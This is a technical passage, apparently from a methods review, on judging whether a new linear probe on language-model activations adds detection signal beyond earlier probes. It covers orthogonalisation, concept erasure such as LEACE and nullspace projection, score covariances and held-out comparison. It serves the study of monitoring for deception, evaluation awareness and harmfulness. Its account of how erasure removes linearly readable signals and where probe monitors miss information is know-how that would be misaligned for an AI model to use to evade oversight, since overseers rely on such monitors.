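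Such values show that the code works, but they are not evidence of novelty, because Gram–Schmidt makes any linearly independent vectors perpendicular, including random ones. *GEMS* ran random vectors through the same procedure as a control. The two sets were equally orthogonal, but when all three meaningful directions were active, each raised the probability of its associated vocabulary on about 77% of prompts on average, compared with about 48% for the random vectors. The retained shares would have been more informative than the final cosines. For example, three directions with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.8 retain shares of 1, 0.36 and 0.29.

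*GEMS* treats the order of its directions as an adjustable setting. This is reasonable for steering, where the aim is to keep the directions from interfering with one another, but not for testing redundancy, where changing the order changes the result.

### Subtracting from a finished probe or training a new one

The team can also obtain a probe perpendicular to earlier ones by removing the projection onto the earlier span from every activation x, which leaves x′, and training a new probe on x′. Training on x′ lets the weights adapt to the missing component. Applying the finished direction v to x′ without retraining would give the same result as applying r, the remainder from before, to x, because v·x′ = r·x.

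For a difference in means, the two procedures give the same direction, because the difference between the projected means is the projection of the original difference. For Fisher's linear discriminant and logistic regression, the two directions usually differ, and can differ by a lot.

Suppose activations have three entries, each with variance 1 within a class. The first two have a correlation of 0.8, and the third is independent of both. The mean activation is higher by (1, 0.5, 0.5) for texts with the new behaviour than for texts without it, and an earlier probe uses only the first entry. If the scores follow normal distributions, the AUROCs for detecting the new behaviour are as follows.

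| Probe | Weights | AUROC alone | Best AUROC combined with the earlier probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier probe | (1, 0, 0) | 0.76 | – |
| New probe, Fisher's linear discriminant | (1, −0.5, 0.3) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| New probe after subtraction | (0, −0.5, 0.3) | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| New probe retrained on x′ | (0, 1, 1) | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The second entry rises with the behaviour, but Fisher's method gives it a negative weight to cancel noise in the first entry. Once the first entry is removed, that noise is gone and the negative weight makes the probe's score fall as the behaviour increases, so the AUROC drops below chance. Retraining corrects the sign and gives a reasonably good probe.

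The ranking reverses in the last column. The probe with an AUROC of 0.45 contains all the added signal, because adding its score to the earlier probe's score reproduces the full Fisher score. The retrained probe has a higher AUROC alone but adds almost nothing, since most of what it detects is already in the first entry.

The score along a remainder is the new probe's score minus fixed multiples of the earlier probes' scores. Any linear combination of the earlier scores and the new score can therefore be rewritten using the remainder's score instead, and vice versa, so the best combination predicts the label equally well with either. Subtraction changes only how the new probe performs by itself, which is a poor guide to what it adds.

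Such cancelling weights appear to be common in real models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the weights of 150 probes with their activation patterns and found a median cosine similarity of 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The patterns were almost identical to the differences in means, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99. Teams that use trained weights therefore can't assume that a subtracted probe will behave like a weaker version of the original.

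Retraining has a different weakness, because the new probe may recover the old one's information from elsewhere in the activation. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a label y appears twice in the activation, h = (y, y), and the first probe reads the first entry. Projecting that entry out leaves (0, y), and a new probe reads y from the second entry without loss. The two probes are perpendicular, but their scores are identical.

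Jiang found this kind of recovery in small models trained on formal tasks, such as tracking how deeply a sequence of brackets is nested. In one transformer, a probe for nesting depth had perfect accuracy, and so did the probe refitted after the first probe's direction was removed. The refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 combinations of task, model and random seed.

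Language models show similar redundancy. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) removed the direction of each harmfulness probe from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct. New probes trained for the same categories again reached high accuracy. The paper suggests that the categories may be separable in a nonlinear space, but the new probes were also linear, so a simpler explanation is that each category lies along several directions.

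### Removing everything linear about a label

If a linear probe can still predict the label after the team removes one direction, the team can keep removing directions until no linear probe can. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (*Null It Out*, 2020) call this iterative nullspace projection. They train a linear classifier for the label, project the vectors onto its nullspace (all vectors it scores as zero, ignoring the constant term), train another classifier on the result, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label.

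Successive classifiers are perpendicular to each other because the projected vectors no longer vary along the earlier directions, so putting weight on those directions would increase a penalised classifier's penalty without improving its fit. The result is a set of perpendicular directions, as in sequential orthogonalisation, but they all belong to one label. A team could use this method to remove information about deception along many directions, rather than only the one its deception probe uses, before training a new probe for another behaviour.

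Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on word vectors with a gender bias. Before projection, a linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The guarantee covers only linear classifiers and only the dataset as a whole. They point out that gender could be hidden across all professions and still be readable among nurses.

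LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, achieves the same aim in one step. Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that no linear predictor can do better than a constant one if and only if every class has the same average activation. The "if" direction follows because, for a convex loss such as that of logistic regression, replacing each activation with its class average never increases a linear predictor's expected loss. If all the class averages are equal, this replacement gives every text the same activation, so the predictor can only output a constant.

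Of all the linear maps (with a constant) that equalise the averages, LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For a yes-or-no label, its formula reduces to

x′ = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·δ)] δ

where μ is the overall average activation, δ is the difference in means and w = Σ⁻¹δ, with Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. In the terms of Haufe and colleagues, it measures the behaviour with the classifier's weights and subtracts it along the activation pattern.

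The two-entry example with a correlation of 0.8 shows how this differs from ordinary projection. In that example, the class averages differ by (1, 0), and Fisher's weights are proportional to (1, −0.8).

| Operation | Difference between class averages afterwards | Best linear AUROC afterwards | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project out the weights (1, −0.8) | (0.39, 0.49) | 0.63 | 0.37 |
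| Project out the difference in means (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| LEACE | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Projecting out the weights leaves the class averages different, which is why Ravfogel and colleagues repeat the projection over many rounds. Projecting out the difference in means makes the averages equal in one step, but it erases everything else in the first entry. LEACE replaces the first entry with 0.8 times the second, which is the best linear estimate of it that doesn't use the label. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that LEACE and projecting out the difference in means coincide when the activations have mean zero and uncorrelated entries with variance one.

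The difference in dimensions removed is larger with many classes. Belrose and colleagues used both methods to erase information about 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. After the iterative projection, a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common part of speech.

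LEACE's guarantee is exact only for the texts used to compute the averages, so the class averages will differ slightly on new texts. Nonlinear classifiers may still separate the classes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also points out that equal averages don't force the AUROC to 0.5. If every text without the behaviour scores 0, while three quarters of those with it score 1 and the rest score −3, both averages are 0 but the AUROC is 0.75.

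Erasing a label can also remove part of another behaviour that tends to occur with it. In the earlier example, the difference in means for deception was u + 0.6v, where v was the effect of evaluation awareness. Erasing deception would therefore also weaken the evidence for evaluation awareness. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a later variant that removes one label's linear information while preserving the covariance between the activations and a second label. This suits a team that wants to keep a useful monitor for the second behaviour, but it also preserves some of the overlap the team may want to measure.

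### Perpendicular weights and correlated scores

Perpendicular directions don't have to give uncorrelated scores. The covariance between the scores of two probes is

Cov(w₁·x, w₂·x) = w₁ᵀΣw₂

This is a dot product that weights every pair of entries by their covariance, given by Σ. It equals the ordinary dot product only if the entries are uncorrelated and all have variance one.

In the two-entry example with a correlation of 0.8, this covariance is 0.8 for the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). To make the second score uncorrelated with the first, the team subtracts 0.8 times the first direction from the second, which gives (−0.8, 1). The score covariance is then −0.8 + 0.8 = 0, but the two directions now have a cosine similarity of −0.62. In this example, no direction perpendicular to the first gives a score uncorrelated with the first score.

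Real activations are far from the case in which the two criteria agree. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a truth direction accounted for about 1% of the variance in one layer's activations, while one perpendicular direction accounted for about 33%. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found fewer than 100 effective dimensions of variance in activations with 8,192 entries. Two directions can therefore differ in thousands of dimensions that hardly affect any score.

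Replacing every dot product in the Gram–Schmidt algorithm with aᵀΣb makes the scores uncorrelated. The retained share is then the share of the new score's variance that no linear combination of the earlier scores can predict. In the two-entry example it is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whereas the ordinary retained share is 1. The team can run every probe on the same texts and compute the covariances between the scores directly, so it doesn't need to estimate all of Σ. For ten probes, these covariances form a 10 × 10 table.

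The choice of texts still affects what the weighted subtraction removes. If the texts include examples with and without a behaviour, two probes that both detect it will have correlated scores even when their errors are unrelated, and the subtraction will remove this correlation. With a covariance computed within each class, the subtraction removes only the noise that the probes share.

The same weighting gives a better measure of similarity between probes. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, define it as

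w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

which is the correlation between the two scores on the texts that supply Σ. They took a probe trained on one dataset, compared it with a reference probe trained on another, and used Σ from the second. Across several models, layers and subjects, a straight-line fit to the weighted similarity explained at least 93% of the variation in the first probe's AUROC on the second dataset. The ordinary cosine similarity explained between 6% and 72%.

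Ying and colleagues derive this relationship for balanced classes with normally distributed scores and a reference probe close to Fisher's linear discriminant. When they used differences in means instead, the explained variation fell from 98% to 79%. The measure also requires labelled texts from the second dataset to train the reference probe, and a team could use those texts to compute the AUROC directly. The measure is therefore mainly useful for explaining why one probe works on another's data.

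The distinction affects how to interpret probes that are almost perpendicular before orthogonalisation. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* treats the low cosine similarities between its six probes' weights as confirmation that the six properties are structurally independent. The highest similarity is 0.25, so subtracting one direction from another would remove at most about 6% of its squared length. The six scores could still be strongly correlated across prompts, and computing their correlations on a common set of prompts would test this.

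## What dot products and principal components show

Before orthogonalising its probes, a team can check them for redundancy using only their weight vectors. It can compute the cosine similarity of every pair, the share of a new direction that remains after projecting out all the earlier ones, and the principal components of the whole set. These checks take seconds, but they don't account for how the activations vary, so they don't measure how strongly the probes' scores are correlated.

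### Redundancy that pairwise cosines miss

For K directions of length one, the cosine similarities form a K × K matrix, C, with ones on the diagonal. The directions can be linearly dependent even if every other entry is small, because a new direction can have a small cosine similarity with each earlier direction and still lie entirely within their span.

Take 25 mutually perpendicular directions, u₁ to u₂₅, and a new direction made equally from all of them:

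v = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₂₅)/5

The new direction has length one, and its cosine similarity with each of the 25 earlier directions is 1/5 = 0.2. Subtracting its projection onto any one of them removes 0.2² = 4% of its squared length. Subtracting its projection onto all 25 removes 25 × 4% = 100%, so the retained share is zero. Apart from a constant, the new probe's score is the sum of the 25 earlier scores divided by five.

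Adding up squared cosines works only if the earlier directions are perpendicular to each other. Where they overlap, the sum counts the shared part repeatedly. In the worked example of Gram–Schmidt, the third direction had cosine similarities of 0.6 and 0.864 with the first two. Their squares add up to 1.11, as if the earlier directions covered more than all of it. The correct formula is

retained share = 1 − cᵀG⁻¹c

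where c lists the cosine similarities between the new direction and the earlier ones, and G is the table of cosine similarities among the earlier ones. It gives 0.23, the same value as Gram–Schmidt. The team can also invert the complete table C. One divided by the k-th diagonal entry of C⁻¹ is the retained share of direction k when it comes last, so a single inversion gives this figure for every probe.

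Near-duplicates among the earlier probes can make the retained share misleading. The directions (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, but together they span the whole plane. A new direction (0, 1) therefore has a retained share of zero, even though its cosine similarities with them are only 0 and 0.1. Its score is about ten times the small difference between the two earlier scores, so in principle it adds nothing. But nobody would use two copies of one detector this way, and the angle between them may be estimation error. The team should drop the duplicate before testing the new probe.

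### Centring and length

Principal components summarise a whole set of directions. The team makes the K directions the columns of a matrix and computes its singular values. If each direction has length one, the squared singular values are the eigenvalues of C and add up to K. Dividing the largest squared value by K gives the first component's share, and the effective rank follows from adding up the largest squared values.

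The result depends on whether the team centres the directions beforehand, by subtracting their average, and whether it also scales them to equal length beforehand.

| Set of directions | Treatment | Share of first component | Effective rank at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 directions of length one, every cosine 0.95 | Not centred | 95% | 1 |
| The same 55 | Centred | 2% | 49 |
| Ten perpendicular directions, one of length 10 and nine of length 1 | Not centred | 92% | 1 |
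| The same ten | Scaled to length one, not centred | 10% | 9 |

The uncentred calculation is the relevant one for redundancy because it measures how far the directions point the same way, whereas centring makes it measure how they differ from one another. This holds only if all the directions have length one. Otherwise, a single long direction can make ten unrelated probes appear to share one direction.

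Even a valid effective rank of 1 doesn't mean the probes are copies of each other. In the first row of the table, each direction still has a retained share of 0.05 against the other 54. This retained part is negligible under the threshold, but it contains everything that distinguishes one category from another.

### What to compare an overlap with

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value. The squared cosines of a direction with 4,096 perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/4,096, whose square root is 1/64. A cosine similarity of 0.1 between two probes is therefore far too large for two random directions to produce by chance.

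The difference in means between two random samples of texts lies mostly along the directions in which activations vary most, so even probes that detect nothing do not point in purely random directions. If the variance were spread evenly over 100 dimensions, two such probes would typically have a cosine similarity of 0.1. The team can find the right baseline for its own model by shuffling the labels, refitting its probes and computing the cosines again.

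The dot product between two probe directions can be judged on a scale that runs from the value expected by chance to the value for two versions of the same probe trained on different texts. Those two versions will not have exactly the same direction, and probes for different behaviours are unlikely to agree better than they do.

This ceiling can be low. Suppose a behaviour shifts the average activation by 4 units along one direction, and within each class all 4,096 entries vary independently with variance 1. With 200 texts per class, the sampling error in the difference in means has a squared length of about 2 × 4,096/200 = 41, compared with 4² = 16 for the true difference. Two probes refitted on fresh texts then have a cosine similarity of about 16/(16 + 41) = 0.28, even though both detect the behaviour well, with AUROCs of 0.93.

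| Directions compared | Typical cosine | Retained share against one other | Retained share against ten others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 4,096 dimensions | 0.016 | 0.9998 | 0.998 |
| Random, variance spread evenly over 100 dimensions | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Refits of one probe, as in the example | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Random texts with a shared control set | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The refit row is the most important. After orthogonalising against ten versions of the same probe, an eleventh still has a retained share of 78%, all of it sampling error. Real activations vary less evenly, so the numbers will differ, but readers can't interpret a retained share reported without a refit for comparison.

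Refits also allow a rough correction. If two probes agree with their own refits at cosine similarities a and b, and their errors are independent, the expected cosine similarity between them is

observed ≈ true × √(ab)

With a = b = 0.28, an observed value of 0.25 would imply a true value of about 0.89. Spearman's correction for unreliable psychological tests has the same form. Refits on two halves of the training data understate the agreement that the full data would give.

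The random seed can also affect a probe's weights. Penalised logistic regression has one best solution, so the seed affects its weights only through how the data is split. A probe that also learns how to weight tokens may reach different weights from different starting points. Bajwa and Poesio trained such a probe with three seeds and averaged the weight vectors for steering, which should reduce this variation.

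### Fifty-five harm categories and one component

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained the harmfulness probes mentioned in the previous section, one linear probe for each of 55 categories of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They used 10 prompts for each category and, as the safe baseline, 10 prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. They apparently used the same 10 Alpaca prompts for every category.

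They took activations from the attention outputs in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at every prompt token. The probes had a mean accuracy of 0.90 and a mean AUROC of 0.97 on held-out data. These figures were probably calculated over tokens rather than prompts, since the held-out tenth of 20 prompts is only two, too few to give accuracies that all lie a little above 0.84. The effective sample is therefore much smaller than the number of tokens suggests.

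Shah and colleagues then computed the singular values of the 55 weight vectors. Their formula does not centre or scale the vectors. At a 95% threshold, the effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. They conclude that harmfulness occupies a strikingly low-rank subspace.

If the weight vectors are about equally long, this result requires their directions to be almost parallel. The largest eigenvalue of the cosine table must be at least 0.95 × 55 = 52.25. The table's squared entries have the same sum as its squared eigenvalues, so they total at least 52.25² = 2,730. Subtracting the 55 ones on the diagonal and dividing by the other 2,970 entries gives an average squared cosine of 0.90, or a typical cosine similarity of 0.95.

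Sampling error in a shared baseline produces cosine similarities of only about 0.5, so it can't explain a value this high. The ten Alpaca prompts must differ systematically from the harm prompts. This common difference must be more than four times as long as the part specific to each category, by the earlier formula for unusual controls.

The common difference could be harmfulness, or the format, length or subject matter that distinguishes questions in a harm benchmark from Alpaca's instructions. The singular values would look the same in either case.

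Other results in the paper suggest that harmfulness is not the whole explanation. Shah and colleagues listed the ten words that most strongly activated each selected probe in a separate collection of prompts. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their ten words, including "the", "Halifax" and "Fairfield". A weapons probe should not respond most strongly to such words, so both probes may have partly learned to detect text unlike Alpaca's instructions.

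The small differences between the 55 directions don't seem to follow the meaning of the categories either. Shah and colleagues clustered the weight vectors and compared the clusters with the dataset's broader groups of harms. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, averaged 0.0003 across layers and never exceeded 0.072. With ten prompts per category, much of the difference between the directions may be noise.

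They also cite an experiment on the running model as support for the low rank. On 100 harmful prompts, removing all 55 directions raised the share of safe responses from 0.89 to 0.91, and so did removing only the dominant direction. But each increase is only two responses, so the matching results are weak evidence that the dominant direction contains everything in the other 54.

The team would learn more by comparing each category with its own set of harmless questions of the same form and subject, such as questions about the history of weapons. If the effective rank stayed at 1, the common component would be much more likely to represent harmfulness. The team could also train probes to tell one category of harm from another, which would require no harmless baseline.

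### How a perpendicular direction can carry the same concept

When Shah and colleagues retrained each probe after removing its direction from the activations, mean accuracy fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, and mean AUROC from 0.97 to 0.96. In Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, mean accuracy stayed at 0.89, but mean AUROC fell from 0.98 to about 0.90, and the lowest single AUROC was 0.35.

The new probes can use only what is perpendicular to the old ones, yet they detect the same categories almost as well. This can happen because projecting out a probe's weights usually leaves the class averages different. In the study of chain-of-thought directions for Llama 3.1 8B, the median cosine similarity between the weights and the difference between the averages was about 0.3. At that similarity, the removal leaves 1 − 0.3² = 91% of the difference's squared length, so a new probe can find the label again without a second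 representation of the category. Duplicate copies of the label in the activation, as in Jiang's example, would have the same effect, and retraining alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

The 55 retrained directions again had a dominant component, but it was weaker. The effective rank was 1 in every layer at a threshold of 84%, and above 1 in every layer at 95%. Shah and colleagues infer that the new probes lie roughly along a second line perpendicular to the first. That line would separate all 55 categories from the same ten Alpaca prompts, so the question about the baseline applies to it too.

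This is a problem for a test of novelty, because a team that didn't know the labels would see two perpendicular sets of directions and might conclude that it had 55 detectors for one thing and 55 for another.

### Six states that look independent

*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* reports the opposite pattern: the probes are almost perpendicular, and a single component dominates the differences in means. The probes cover six properties: evaluation awareness, self-assessed capability, perceived risk, computational effort, audience expertise, and intentionality (whether the model is told to answer strictly or explore freely). Each property has 200 pairs of prompts that contain the same question with different framing. For evaluation awareness, the question is framed in one prompt as a test that will be scored and in the other as a casual question from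 a friend.

The largest cosine similarity, 0.25, is between evaluation awareness and intentionality in Qwen3-14B. But many of the cosine similarities compare probes from different layers, sometimes far apart. In Qwen3-14B, evaluation awareness and perceived risk both peak at layer 6, and their cosine similarity is 0.16. Audience expertise peaks at layer 18, and its cosine similarity with every other state is at most 0.02 in absolute value, about what random directions would give. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, computational effort is already perfectly readable at layer 0, while audience expertise peaks at layer 31. The appendix gives only three of the fifteen pairs for this model, which weakens the evidence across "all five models".

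Poor probes also look independent of other probes. In Llama-4-Scout, the audience-expertise probe had an accuracy of 0.43 on a balanced two-way test, which is worse than guessing. Its cosine similarity with each of the other five probes was 0.00. A direction that captures no signal should be nearly perpendicular to everything else, so we can learn little from this result about how Llama-4-Scout represents its audience.

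The training sets are also small. The 400 examples per state leave 320 for training, while the larger models' activations have thousands of dimensions. With more dimensions than examples, many boundaries can separate the training data perfectly, and the one logistic regression selects depends partly on the sample. This estimation error pushes cosine similarities towards zero. If refits of the same probe had a cosine similarity of only 0.28, as in the example above, 0.25 between two different probes would be close to the highest value to expect. Refits may agree much better than that, but the cosines between different probes don't show whether they do.

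All the accuracies for Llama-4-Scout and Qwen3-235B-A22B are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that their test sets had about seven examples instead of the expected 80.

The first principal component explained 72.0% of the variance in the differences in means for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 68.0% for Llama-4-Scout and more than 91% for the other three models. The paper interprets this component as a signal that the prompt has been modified, but that signal should largely cancel in the subtraction because both prompts in a pair contain a framing sentence.

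The explanation also depends on whether the six differences were centred, which the description of the analysis doesn't specify. Centring would remove any component that all six shared equally, and the first principal component would then show where the states differ most. The sixth principal component accounts for 0.0% in every model with complete results. This is consistent with centring, because six centred vectors span at most five dimensions, but the fifth is so small that the sixth could round to 0.0% even without centring.

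Without centring, one framing with a much larger effect could dominate, as in the example of ten perpendicular directions. Scaling the six differences to length one and listing their cosine similarities at a common layer would settle this.

Neither result shows whether a team needs six probes. Steering gives only modest evidence that the states can be controlled separately, because adding a state's direction raised the matching behaviour score by at least 0.10 for one or two of the six states in each model.

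### One label, several directions

Probes for the same behaviour often point in different directions, even when researchers fit them to the same data. This weakens the evidence from low cosine similarity between probes for different behaviours.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave models contradictory instructions. The system prompt, which normally comes from the developer, might demand JSON while the user asks for plain prose. They trained probes on the activation at the prompt's last token to predict which instruction the model would follow. They found directions for this one label using the difference in means, Fisher's linear discriminant and logistic regression, then averaged the absolute cosine similarities between those directions across layers.

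| Methods compared | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means and Fisher's discriminant | 0.022 | 0.052 | 0.031 |
| Difference in means and logistic regression | 0.069 | 0.111 | 0.049 |
| Fisher's discriminant and logistic regression | 0.296 | 0.334 | 0.367 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference in means and Fisher's discriminant are barely closer to each other than two random directions. If a team already had one and fitted the other, the share of the new direction retained after orthogonalising it against the first would be above 0.99, even though both probes predict the same label.

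The difference in means was a weaker classifier than the other two probes in Llama, although Balp-Straffon and colleagues call all three equivalent as classifiers. Its best balanced accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.97 for Fisher's discriminant and 0.92 for logistic regression. A classifier given only which instructions were in conflict, how they were worded and which side gave which one reached 0.80. The difference in means may therefore have detected little more than the type of conflict.

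The comparison between Fisher's discriminant and logistic regression is more convincing. Both clearly beat the 0.80 baseline, and their cosine similarity of 0.30 leaves a retained share of 0.91. Some of the difference between their directions may be noise, although noise alone would not produce an accuracy of 0.97. Balp-Straffon and colleagues added only 10⁻⁶ to stabilise the covariance matrix, and inverting such a matrix can put large weights on directions in which the activations hardly vary.

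Two probes for the same label and layer may also have a low cosine similarity because they were trained at different token positions. In Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, the scores of Fisher probes trained at the last token of the system prompt fell to between 0.47 and 0.53 at other positions, and probes trained at other positions failed in the same way at that token.

A normal workflow can create such mismatches. Bajwa and Poesio chose the best detection layer separately for each of their probes, which was layer 12 for deception, 20 for awareness of high stakes and 19 for sycophancy. These choices make sense for detection, but the resulting directions shouldn't be compared in one table of cosine similarities. To compare them, the team would have to refit all three probes at one layer and accept that some would perform worse there.

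Their deception probes also show that different directions can do well on data like the training set. Two logistic-regression probes, one using the last token and the other averaging over tokens, had AUROCs of 0.996 and 1.000 on texts like those in training, but 0.571 and 0.722 on two other deception datasets combined. In one of those datasets, adding the logistic-regression direction to the activations and adding the difference in means had small, opposite effects on the model's tendency to judge a transcript deceptive.

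The retained share for "the deception direction" therefore depends on the method used to fit that direction. The team should repeat the calculation with each method it would have been willing to use. If the new probe looks redundant under one method and new under another, the result reflects the method at least as much as the model.

### Comparing whole subspaces

When several directions carry each concept, comparing one direction from each can miss the overlap between the concepts. Suppose one concept occupies the first two axes of a space and another occupies the second and third. A probe for the first concept along the first axis is perpendicular to a probe for the other along the third, although the concepts share the second axis.

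A measure of subspace overlap takes all the directions into account. If a₁ to a_k and b₁ to b_k are perpendicular directions of length one that span the two subspaces, then

overlap = (1/k) Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ·bⱼ)²

The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces, 1 for identical ones and 0.5 in the example. For single directions, it is the squared cosine similarity. If we subtract from each direction in the first subspace its projection onto the second, the average retained share is one minus the overlap. Two random 20-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have an overlap of about 20/4,096, or 0.005.

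Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to sentiment, political leaning and expressions of depression in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*. A conceptor is a soft filter that scales each principal component of a set of activations by r/(r + λ), where r is the component's variance and λ is a constant, so it represents a concept by many directions with different strengths. The researchers fitted the conceptors to 100 pairs of opposite sentences for each concept.

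In all five models that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested, sentiment and depression overlapped more with each other than either did with political leaning. This is plausible, since negative sentiment and depression both involve negative feelings. However, they acknowledge that the components also capture topic and wording. Sentences about politics differ from the others in subject matter, which could lower political leaning's overlap with sentiment and depression even if the model represented the attitudes in similar ways.

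Their work also provides a reference value for retained shares. For each concept, they fitted 20 components to some groups of texts, then computed the difference in means for a group they had left out: reviews from another domain, sentences about another symptom, or tweets on another political topic. They measured how much of its squared length the components covered. The following table gives the remainder, which is the retained share.

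| Model | Sentiment, new domain | Depression, new symptom | Political stance, new topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The retained share reaches 0.70 here, even though the concept stays the same and only the topic or domain changes. Sampling error contributes to some of these values, especially for depression, where 196 sentences cover 14 groups of symptoms. Even so, a retained share of 0.4 would not show that a new probe detects a new behaviour, because it might detect an old behaviour in a new setting.

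The choice of centre also affected these results. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues fitted the 20 components for Gemma 2 2B to positive reviews alone. The components covered 52% of the new domain's direction when centred on the average positive review, and 78% when centred on an average that included the negative reviews. Centring on the positive reviews removes their offset from the negative ones, and a sentiment probe relies heavily on that offset.

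### What an angle can rule out

If the retained share is exactly zero, the new direction lies within the span of the earlier ones. As long as all the probes use the same activations and average over tokens in the same way, the new score is then a fixed combination of the earlier scores for every text. It therefore adds no information for any classifier, linear or nonlinear, that already has those scores.

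Separately trained probes will almost never meet this condition, because of sampling error. The split-half check on remainders is more practical. If it gives a cosine similarity near zero, the team has no evidence of a stable new direction, however large the retained share. The probe may still be useful, but the team cannot cite its angle as evidence of that.

A new probe can add signal even when its retained share is small. For example, if an earlier probe lies along (1, 0) and a new one along (0.995, 0.1), the new probe's retained share is 0.01. Suppose the first entry is unrelated noise with variance 1, and the second has a standard deviation of 0.01 within each class and rises by 0.05 when the behaviour is present. Each probe alone is nearly useless because the first entry dominates both scores. But subtracting 0.995 times the earlier score from the new one leaves only the second entry,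 which detects the behaviour with an AUROC above 0.999. Discarding the new probe because of its small retained share would therefore lose almost all the information about the behaviour.

Angles can't be used to compare probes on different parts of a model, because those probes read different activations. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a puzzle-solving network with 27 million parameters and two internal states, one updated slowly and the other quickly. Linear probes detected whether a Sudoku cell broke the row rule with 88.3% accuracy from the slow state and 88.2% from the fast one. The second probe might make exactly the same predictions as the first, or it might correct many of its mistakes, and finding out would require comparing their predictions on the same puzzles.

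## Whether a new probe improves prediction on held-out data

To measure added signal directly, a team fits two models that predict the same label and compares them on texts that neither has seen. Model A uses the earlier probes' scores, s₁ to s_K. Model B uses those scores and the new probe's score, s_new:

A: p = σ(a₀ + a₁s₁ + … + a_K s_K)

B: p = σ(b₀ + b₁s₁ + … + b_K s_K + b·s_new)

Here p is the predicted probability of the behaviour. Model B is the same as model A when b = 0, so it can fit the training texts at least as well as A even if the new score is random noise. Therefore, only a gain on held-out texts is evidence that the new probe adds signal. With ten earlier probes, model B has twelve numbers to fit, so it needs far fewer texts than a probe with thousands of weights.

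The team can compare the two models on log loss, AUROC and detection at a fixed false-alarm rate. Log loss is the average over texts of the quantity that logistic regression minimises, leaving out the penalty on the weights. With base-2 logarithms it is in bits, and a model that always predicts 50% has a log loss of one bit per text. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the texts. Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate is the share of positive texts that score above a threshold exceeded by, say, 1% of ordinary texts. This measure is the closest to how a monitor works in practice.

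Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate requires many ordinary texts. One of Bajwa and Poesio's deception test sets has only 27 honest examples, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 3.7%. Even with 1,000 ordinary texts, if ten exceed the threshold, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%.

AUROC is a poor measure of improvement when the earlier probes are already good. Medical statisticians see this when they test whether a new blood marker improves a diagnosis, which is the same problem. In simulations in *Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2012), the gain in AUROC from a new marker was inversely proportional to the accuracy of the model without it. In an example from *Alternative Performance Measures for Prediction Models*, a new marker raised AUROC by only 2.3%, from 0.822 to 0.841, but raised a score based on the squared errors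 of the predicted probabilities by 12.4%.

Another mistake is to test the same gain twice. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) describes investigators who first test whether the new marker's coefficient differs from zero, then test on the same data whether AUROC has improved, and often get conflicting results. Both tests address the same hypothesis, since a score with a coefficient of zero can't change the AUROC. One test is enough, and the change in AUROC or detection then estimates the size of the gain. For probes, testing the new probe's coefficient b is valid only if the probe was trained on texts other than those used for the test, because a direction with 4,096 weights can fit its own training labels by chance.

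### Conditional probing

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed this comparison for whole activations. They train one probe on a baseline B joined to a representation φ(X) of the text X, train another on the baseline alone, and subtract their performance on separate data:

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

The square brackets join two vectors end to end, and the 0 is a vector of zeros that keeps the inputs the same length. In the original experiments, B was a word's embedding, the vector a model assigns to a word before taking its context into account. For a team with existing probes, B is the list of those probes' scores and φ(X) is the new probe's score.

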